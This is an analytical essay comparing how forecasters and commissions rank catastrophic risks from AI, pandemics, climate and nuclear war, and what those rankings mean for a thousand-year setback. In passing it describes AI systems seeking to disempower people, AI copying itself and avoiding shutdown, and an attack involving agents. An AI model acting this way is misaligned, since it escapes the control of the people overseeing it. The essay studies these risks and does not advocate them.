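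LEAP's wording, "directly caused by AI", still leaves it unclear whether some catastrophes count. A virus that an AI system releases on its own would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether one that a terrorist designs with an AI system's help would. Experts who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with the other dangers that a catastrophe without any AI involvement is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share saw the older hazards as substantial threats in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same disasters and still report very different shares for AI.

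The most sensible way to compare hazards is to count each disaster once and attribute to AI only the risk it adds. The published medians can't be corrected this way, because nobody asked the forecasters how much of their nuclear or disease risk involved AI. A rough test is to move some of that risk to AI and see whether the ranking changes. The superforecasters put nuclear war at 4% and AI at 2.13%. If a quarter of the nuclear risk came from wars that AI would cause, and they had not already counted those wars under AI, moving that quarter to AI would reverse the order, with AI at 3.13% and nuclear war at 3%.

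## Comparing rankings that measure harm differently

Rankings of AI, pandemics and climate change disagree partly because researchers count shared disasters differently, and partly because they measure different kinds of harm over different periods. One group adds up the years of healthy life that people could lose by 2100, while another estimates the chance that a million people will die within five years. Each approach can produce a sound ranking for its own purpose, but neither accounts for how long recovery would take.

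### How the Lancet Commission measured harm

In October 2026 the medical journal The Lancet published the report of its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health. The commission's 35 members, who came from several fields, examined hundreds of possible threats and selected 17. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a threat qualified only if it could cause the loss of at least one billion *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs) by 2100, there was enough data to model it, and governments had real scope to reduce it. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused the loss of about 500 million.

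For each threat, the commission modelled plausible best and worst futures for the years 2025 to 2100. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it compared threats by the difference between the two. In a hypothetical example, if a disease caused the loss of 30 billion DALYs in its worst future and 12 billion in its best, its score would be 18 billion, because the commission counts only the loss that better policy could prevent. For nuclear war and AI, which may never cause a disaster, the commission also took the probability of one into account.

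| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |
| Natural pandemics | More than 1 billion |

Most of these figures appear in Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). The figure for natural pandemics is less precise. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes it as about the same as AI's, but says the same of obesity, whose figure is more than twice AI's. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that education and income inequality ranked next after obesity, so the figure for natural pandemics should be below 13.8 billion.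 Natural pandemics probably rank well above climate change, but it is unclear whether they rank above AI.

The scores are hard to interpret as a list of dangers. The commission calculated each one separately, and Dockrill warns against adding them together because the same person's ill health can count under several threats. Some of the benefit of better education comes from slower population growth, which leaves fewer people to fall ill. Counting this as a benefit makes sense in a forecast of disease, but less illness overall does not always mean a stronger civilisation. In an accompanying editorial, The Lancet said the commission aimed to prompt action, not to rank the threats.

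### Why AI and nuclear war stand apart

The commission arranged its findings as a pyramid, with malicious AI and nuclear conflict at the top because it judged that only these two of the 17 threats could cause human extinction by 2100. It considered both unlikely. The other 15, including natural pandemics and climate change, form the next level as major catastrophic threats. In the same report, AI ranks above obesity by potential for extinction but below it by avoidable DALYs, with less than half of obesity's total.

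The "malicious AI" category covers more than misuse. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage in which the commission includes loss of control to AI systems that seek to disempower or eliminate people. The category also includes biological weapons designed with AI and nuclear weapons that operate autonomously. But the commission also lists the use of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a nuclear conflict could begin. A nuclear war started by AI could therefore fit either category, so the small gap between their scores is not good evidence that AI is the greater danger.

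The commission had no past cases to model, so it relied on forecasts for the chance of extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission gave two estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100: 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. Both figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so citing the commission's report and the tournament as separate evidence would count the same forecasts twice. The forecasts are also four years older than the report.

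AI's rank by DALYs depends heavily on the choice between these two probabilities. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of ten billion people, the loss would be 400 billion DALYs. Multiplying by the specialists' 3% gives an expected loss of 12 billion, more than the commission's figure for nuclear conflict. The superforecasters' 0.4% gives 1.6 billion, less than its figure for climate change. This rough calculation is not the commission's own, and it leaves out AI disasters short of extinction.

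CNN points out that researchers can measure obesity's effects on health today, whereas estimates for AI are theoretical because no worldwide malicious AI event has happened. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page about the commission co-chair's work, calls malicious AI a "wildcard". Two scores can therefore deserve very different amounts of confidence even if they are given to the same number of digits.

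### Where climate change and pandemics come

The commission's 1.89 billion DALYs for climate change is the extra harm from about 4.4°C of warming compared with about 1.8°C, so it leaves out the harm that would happen even at 1.8°C. Europa Press reports that the figure includes direct harm from causes such as extreme heat and air pollution, but not drought, displacement or effects on mental health. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* adds that the losses would keep growing after 2100 without sharp cuts in emissions.

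These omissions all make climate change look less harmful, but some matter more than others for a thousand-year setback. Counting depression and heat-related illness more fully would raise the number of DALYs without making a worldwide collapse seem much more likely. Drought matters more, because several large harvests could fail in the same year. If a revised estimate included drought and was ten times higher, it would be worth checking whether the increase came from many small losses or from a few scenarios with severe famine.

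Pandemics also rank above climate change by average deaths. In October 2024, another Lancet commission estimated that pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year over the long run, more than even pessimistic projections for climate change in the coming decades (Health Policy Watch, *World can halve premature deaths by 2050, Lancet Commission reports*). At that rate, pandemics would kill almost 190 million people over 75 years.

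Much of that average must come from pandemics worse than COVID-19. A pandemic that killed 15 million people and had a 2% chance of occurring each year would add only 300,000 deaths a year to the average. The rest would have to come from more frequent outbreaks or from rarer, much deadlier ones, and the evidence on the deadliest is weak. A high average death toll from diseases that pass within a few years also gives little reason to expect a very long setback.

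### What a count of healthy years leaves out

DALYs are useful for comparing threats because they include disability as well as death and give more weight to a child's death than to an old person's. They also allow health ministers to compare a vaccine programme with a tobacco tax. They are a reasonable choice for anyone deciding how to protect the health of people alive this century.

The commission's measure is a poor choice for judging a thousand-year setback, mainly because it stops counting in 2100. If civilisation collapsed in 2090, it would include the deaths and the first ten years of hardship, but the total would be the same whether people recovered by 2150 or in the year 5000.

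Averages also don't show how severe a disaster would be. The Tribune reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avert an estimated 133 million deaths by 2100, after allowing for the probability of war. This average could come from a 50% chance of a war that killed 266 million people or about a 2.7% chance of one that killed five billion. The smaller war would leave most of the world's industry in place, while the larger one might not. Two experts could therefore agree on the estimate of 133 million deaths but disagree greatly about the chance of a setback lasting thousands of years.

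The commission's criteria also excluded some of the most relevant hazards. Dockrill explains that the commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely this century. It left out mirror-image bacteria (mirror life) because it is too early to estimate the danger. That is sensible for a model that needs data. But mirror life is one of the few biological hazards that could prevent recovery for centuries, so its absence from the list is not evidence that it can be ignored.

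### The Delphi study's lower threshold

A study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland shows how a low threshold for harm and a short period can make AI look extremely dangerous. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI using the *Delphi method*, in which experts make estimates, see the rest of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more.

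An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society. A million people is about 0.012% of the world's population, and about one eight-hundredth of the death toll in forecasters' definition of a global catastrophe. COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, but the world economy was growing again by 2021.

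The financial threshold is even easier to reach in practice. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion but did not set civilisation back. Any one of the three kinds of harm counts as a catastrophic outcome, so the probability of such an outcome is at least as high as the probability of the most likely kind. A 10% chance could come almost entirely from expensive fraud or cyberattacks that killed hardly anyone.

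The 18 risks can't be combined into one probability without knowing how much they overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If all 18 descriptions applied to the same event, the chance would be only 10%. The risks probably do overlap, because a single cyberattack could count as misuse, a security failure and damage to infrastructure. The study is useful for deciding which AI problems need attention soon, but it can't by itself support a conclusion about a thousand-year setback, because its threshold doesn't separate outcomes that would grow thousands of times larger and also prevent recovery from the rest.

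### RAND and the World Economic Forum

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security, uses a definition closer to the question here. It covers incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale", or even cause extinction. The report follows a 2022 law that named six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes.

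This definition mentions a setback but sets no minimum duration for it, and a hazard can also qualify by causing significant harm without any setback. This breadth suits emergency planning, where leaving out a serious danger is worse than including one from which people would recover. It also explains why the assessment includes climate change, although ordinary warming did not meet the much stricter test in RAND's later report on extinction.

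For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, instead asked experts and leaders to rate how severe various risks would be over two years and over ten. Larson, Dodoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* that the Forum ranks false information as a greater short-term threat than extreme weather, armed conflict between states, or cyber insecurity.

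The order of the risks depends heavily on the period covered. Harmful effects of AI came thirtieth in the two-year ranking but fifth in the ten-year one, and extreme weather rose to first. The respondents apparently expected harm from AI and the climate to build up over the decade. A two-year ranking is therefore a poor basis for dismissing AI, and even ten years is too short to include most of the effects of warming.

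The Forum's ratings also have no fixed unit of harm. One respondent might call false information severe because it could decide an election, and another might give extreme weather the same rating because it could kill thousands. Averaging their answers shows which problems concern them most, but not how many people would die or whether anyone could rebuild afterwards.

Public opinion has the same limitation when pollsters ask people which danger worries them. Someone may worry more about AI than about nuclear war because AI threatens their job, without thinking that it is more likely to destroy civilisation. Asking for a probability helps. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the public thought the smaller kind of AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was half as likely as superforecasters did. People who follow AI closely may expect more accidents of this size because they know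 of more ways for one to happen.

### An example with two hazards

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can affect a ranking. Suppose a world of eight billion people faces two hazards over the next 75 years.

- **A slow hazard** has a 95% chance of happening. It would kill 150 million people, two million each year from the start, but would leave industry and farming in place.
- **A sudden hazard** has a 2% chance of happening, including a 0.1% chance within the first ten years. It would kill 7.5 billion people almost at once and destroy industry everywhere. If it happened, there would be a 10% chance that the survivors needed a thousand years or more to recover.

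| Measure | Slow hazard | Sudden hazard | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over 75 years | 0.95 × 150 million = 142.5 million | 0.02 × 7.5 billion = 150 million | Sudden, narrowly |
| Expected deaths within ten years | 0.95 × 20 million = 19 million | 0.001 × 7.5 billion = 7.5 million | Slow |
| Chance of a thousand-year setback | 0 | 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% | Sudden |

The ranking by expected deaths is the least stable. If new evidence halved the probability of the sudden hazard to 1%, its expected deaths would fall to 75 million and the slow hazard would rank first. Its chance of causing a setback would fall to 0.1%, but the sudden hazard would still rank first on that measure because the slow one cannot cause a setback.

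If the sudden hazard killed all eight billion people, its expected deaths would rise to 160 million, but its chance of causing a thousand-year setback would drop to zero because nobody would be left to recover. The two hazards would then tie at zero in a ranking by setbacks alone. Anyone using such a ranking to decide what to prevent should therefore list extinction beside it.

A government planning hospitals for the next decade has good reason to use expected deaths within ten years, and a health ministry might prefer DALYs. Someone judging the danger of a thousand-year setback needs the third measure, even though its inputs are the hardest to estimate. One way to check whether a list ranks setbacks rather than deaths is to double the number of people the slow hazard kills while leaving industry intact. Its expected deaths would rise to 285 million, well above those of the sudden hazard,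 but its chance of causing a setback would still be zero, so it should not move up the list.

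## Judging how far the forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but participants in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts for the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had clear answers. Readers might hope that this record would show whether to believe the AI experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, or the superforecasters, who put it at 2.13%.

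### The first 38 answers

The participants' forecasts about AI were poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
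| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were closely connected, because language models improved faster than most people expected and that raised all four scores. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but these figures assume that the results were independent.

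Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

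Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favoured these simple methods. Assuming no change works well for any rare disaster until it happens, so this result is little help in forecasting one. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's number.

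The participants' mistake about AI progress does not show that they underestimated AI risk. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives and a 4% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then 2%. If faster progress makes the arrival of powerful AI certain, the total rises to 4%. It would rise further only if AI that arrived sooner were also more dangerous, as many LEAP panellists believe. Scores on mathematics tests are good evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive, but hardly any evidence about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

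According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament's participants also disagreed less about AI's near future than about its dangers. Their accuracy on the 38 questions was not associated with how high or low they estimated long-range risk to be. Months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

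The record therefore supports giving the experts of 2022 more weight on the speed of AI progress, but not on the chance of catastrophe. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If the participants who do best on the 2030 questions also share a view of long-range risk, giving both groups equal weight on risk will look like a mistake.

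### An experiment in changing minds

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who were either sceptical or concerned about AI risk to find out why they disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organisers chose people for their views, neither group's median estimates what experts in general believe.

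The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and might change someone's forecast for 2100.

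| Forecast for AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe, mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Existential catastrophe, range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, median | 1% | 32% |

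Even the small changes in the forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The 20% and 0.12% forecasts are a poor guide to the risk of a thousand-year setback because of how existential catastrophe was defined. Short of extinction, an event counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, so a 50,000-year collapse would not have qualified. The question about the death of 60% of humanity is more relevant, although it includes extinction and doesn't cover how long recovery would take. On that question, the concerned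 group's median was 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. The sceptics evidently thought that many disasters would leave survivors, but this explains only part of the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four larger differences:

- how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
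- how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first difference is over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median estimate was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The two groups gave similar chances that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group.

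These differences reflected a deeper disagreement about where to start. Sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group began with the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived, and argued that people would survive only if many things went right. Each side could therefore say that the other's view depended on a long chain of assumptions.

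Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary continued the argument. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have more to explain than those who don't, so a long argument isn't a sign of bias. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong warning sign. The second reader has a point about confidence, because a long argument that persuades mainly those who already accept its conclusion cannot justify a precise 20%, though it may justify taking the possibility seriously.

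One of the best cruxes was whether METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another of their examples shows why even a good question may change so little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and otherwise it falls to 0.41%. The average must equal the original estimate:

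0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The Hugging Face attack is at most partial evidence on METR's question, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

### How fast AI advanced in 2026

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One measure of that progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch put the best model of August 2025, GPT-5, at about 150, so the record rose by about 16 points in just over a year, close to its average pace since late 2024. But the index is an abstract scale, and a gain of 16 points does not show what new work a model can do.

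METR's *time horizon* is easier to interpret. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. A stricter version requires an 80% success rate. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In the same survey, superforecasters expected a horizon of eight hours by 2028 and experts by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so their forecasts from that year may no longer reflect their views.

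In November, METR updated its measurements with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow tenfold in a year. By the end of 2030 it would exceed 200 years of one person's work, far longer than any task researchers could give a person for comparison.

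The models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers, as in programming and mathematics, so progress on those tasks may not carry over to work such as choosing a research direction.

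Progress inside AI companies may be faster than public models suggest. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. But Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

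Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the tests do. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, if extended, would predict. This seriously challenges the assumption that a week-long test task is equivalent to a week of ordinary work. His evidence is less informative about Anthropic, which has not released data as detailed.

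Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise the three scenarios for 2030 that the institute has used.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
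| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as a person | Help in any home or factory |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In software, the best models of late 2026 appear to have passed the slow scenario's level and to be approaching the moderate one, with four years left. AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on a harder tier than those the survey question covered.

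At this pace, at least moderate progress by 2030 looks more likely than slow progress. The rapid scenario is harder to judge because it requires robots that can work almost anywhere, which neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon measures. It also requires systems much more reliable than ones that complete a task half the time. If the gap between tests and real work keeps growing, as Naam expects, the slow scenario will become more plausible again.

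Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. These are not quite probabilities, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute's summary also gives no figure for the risk of catastrophe under moderate progress. If that risk is between 2% and 10%, weighting the three scenarios by these shares gives an overall risk of roughly 4% to 8%. Measuring progress more precisely would narrow this range, but it wouldn't settle how dangerous capable AI is. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues similarly found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

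### Who answers, and what they are asked

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 took part. The half of participants who put the risk from AI at 5% or more make up about 7% of everyone invited, and the survey did not measure the views of people who did not reply. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who did not respond, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard. Non-response could bias the result in either direction, because people may ignore the invitation if they consider the danger absurd or if they are too busy working on it.

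LEAP reduces this problem by recruiting prominent people from several fields. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This suggests that the choice of fields has little effect on the results, though people who agree to a long series of surveys may still differ from colleagues who refuse.

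Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers consider the danger serious. Both points are reasonable. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread in the field, but weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

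### Small probabilities and missing base rates

People find very small probabilities hard to express. In an experiment connected with the 2022 tournament, the institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and below 1 in 10 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. Skilled forecasters may be less sensitive to the format, but the sceptics' initial estimates in the adversarial collaboration ranged from one in a billion to 3%.

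When forecasts differ this widely, their average depends heavily on the method used. The ordinary average of the two groups' final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product and gives more weight to very small numbers, is about 1.5%. No way of combining the two is neutral, so a single "expert average" can hide a choice that changes the answer more than sixfold.

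A forecasting record can do little to correct errors at this scale. If 38 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 68% chance that none would happen. If none did, a forecaster who gave every event 1% would score almost the same as one who gave every event 0.01%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting past impacts and calculating orbits. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no tested theory of it, so they regard the published probabilities as guesses that look like measurements. They do not reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP paper, which concerns AI's abilities, adoption and effects.

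Their argument is a good reason not to treat the difference between 2% and 3% as meaningful. It is a less convincing reason to avoid numbers altogether, because a government that divides money between pandemics and AI is already judging their relative danger. Stating a range at least lets others see and challenge that judgement. The lack of a base rate also affects the older hazards, since no two countries have ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons.

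### Fear of a new danger

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offers a psychological explanation for concern about AI. In Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*, he says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they worry more about flying than driving even though flying is safer. On this view, AI would cause alarm whether or not it was very dangerous, because it is unfamiliar, hard to understand and apparently outside people's control.

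This may explain some of the public anxiety, but it does not fit LEAP's results well. The general public is presumably the group least familiar with AI, yet it thought the smaller kind of AI disaster less likely than experts or superforecasters did. Explaining why people fear AI also doesn't show how dangerous it is. People who work with AI every day could just as easily become too comfortable with it.

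Another critic, Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event in light of fears that spread through the effective altruism movement more than a decade ago. A belief formed before the evidence can still be right, but people who hold it should be able to say what would make them less confident. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration did this by agreeing that they would worry less if dangerous abilities had not appeared by 2030, though it is too early to know whether they will.

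Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thinks an escaped virus is a much greater worry than an escaped AI, and considers it "no contest" which is more likely to get out and kill millions. Diseases have killed millions many times and AI never has, which supports his view at that scale. But millions of deaths fall far short of a thousand-year setback, so AI could still be the more likely cause of such a setback even if Etzioni is right.

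### When to discount a quoted figure

Discounting a probability means letting it change one's own estimate less, without assuming that the true number is lower. Several signs justify doing so:

- The threshold is much lower than the headline suggests. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* is about the Delphi study in which a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough.
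- A condition has disappeared. LEAP's 10% applies only if AI progress to 2030 is rapid.
- The cause has become broader in retelling. Broad and Metz give Ord's 1 in 30 as the risk from "a pandemic", but in Ord's table it refers to engineered pandemics, and his figure for natural ones is more than 300 times smaller.
- The organisers selected respondents for their opinions, as in the adversarial collaboration.
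- The respondents put little effort into their answers. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its newest model made them up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.
- The source gives an average without the spread. The final mean among the sceptics was almost four times their median because a few people gave much higher numbers than the rest.
- The forecast is older than the evidence that matters most. The tournament's AI figures date from before ChatGPT, and its participants have since seen their expectations of AI progress fail.

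## Working out a probability for a thousand-year setback

No forecasting panel has put a probability on a thousand-year setback, so anyone who wants one has to build it from smaller estimates. The simplest calculation multiplies three of them:

P(setback from a cause) = P(global catastrophe from that cause) × P(worldwide collapse, given the catastrophe) × P(recovery takes 1,000 years or more, given the collapse)

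The second factor covers only collapses that leave survivors, so it excludes catastrophes that end in extinction. If all three probabilities are 10%, the chance of a setback is 0.1%.

### How much anyone knows about each factor

Only the first factor comes from forecasts. The latest forecasts for AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, in which the median expert gave a probability of 10% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

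Nobody appears to have asked forecasters about the second factor. It is probably well below 50% for most hazards, because the first factor includes disasters that kill just over a tenth of humanity. Rodriguez also doubted that even losing half the population would make civilisation collapse everywhere. Rodriguez's essay on extinction can't provide an estimate because it assumes a collapse has already happened.

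For the third factor, Rodriguez's draft on recovery contains enough to calculate a value for the worst kind of collapse, in which survivors lose farming as well as industry. She assumes that the conditions for an industrial revolution have the same chance of arising in any year. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of waiting more than 1,000 years is e^(−1,000/*m*). Her four average recovery times then give very different answers:

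| Assumption about Britain's industrial revolution | Help from what survivors inherit | Average recovery | Chance of 1,000 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not especially lucky | Large | 100 years | Less than 0.01% |
| Not especially lucky | Small | 3,700 years | 76% |
| Very lucky | Large | 1,000 years | 37% |
| Very lucky | Small | 33,000 years | 97% |

Survivors who kept their farms and books should do better than this. If one collapse in five also destroyed farming and had a 76% chance of a long recovery, while the other four each had a 10% chance, the third factor would be 0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 10%, or about 23%. History suggests a higher figure, although past survivors had no modern textbooks. Jehn (2024) estimates that recovery from a more complex downturn takes around 500 to 2,000 years. If every length in that range were equally likely, two recoveries in three would take more than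 a thousand years.

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal, argues that "likelihood of recovery" means little until someone specifies the cause, the type of collapse and what counts as recovery. This is a good reason to choose the later factors separately for each hazard.

### The calculation for AI

The two values used here for the later factors, 10% and 30%, are illustrations and not forecasts.

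| LEAP scenario | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Setback, if both later factors are 10% | Setback, if both are 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Slow progress | 2% | 0.02% | 0.18% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the result by five, while raising both later factors from 10% to 30% multiplies it by nine. Someone who follows AI closely but has never thought about recovery may therefore be most uncertain about the factors that affect the result most. Weighting LEAP's scenarios gives a range of 4% to 8%, which would put the chance of a setback from AI between 0.04% and 0.72%.

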